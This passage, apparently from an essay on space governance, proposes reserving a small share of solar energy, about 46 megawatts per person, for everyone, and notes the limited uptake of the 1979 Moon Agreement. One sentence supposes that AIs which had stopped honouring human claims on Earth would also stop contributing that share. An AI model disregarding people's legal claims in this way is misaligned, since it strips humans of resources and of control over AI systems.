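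The share of space resources set aside for every person could be small. One billionth of the Sun's output, divided among 8.2 billion people, is about 46 megawatts each, more than 2,000 times the power needed to grow a person's food and keep them warm and sheltered. Governments could require anyone who collects energy or material in space to contribute such a share, and agreeing on this would be easiest before anyone had a large industry there to protect. However, AIs that had stopped honouring claims on Earth would presumably stop contributing too.

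The one attempt at something similar is the Moon Agreement of 1979, which calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, applies the same principle to other bodies in the solar system, and provides for countries to share the benefits of mining fairly. Only 17 countries now belong to it, and none of them has launched a person into space on its own rocket.
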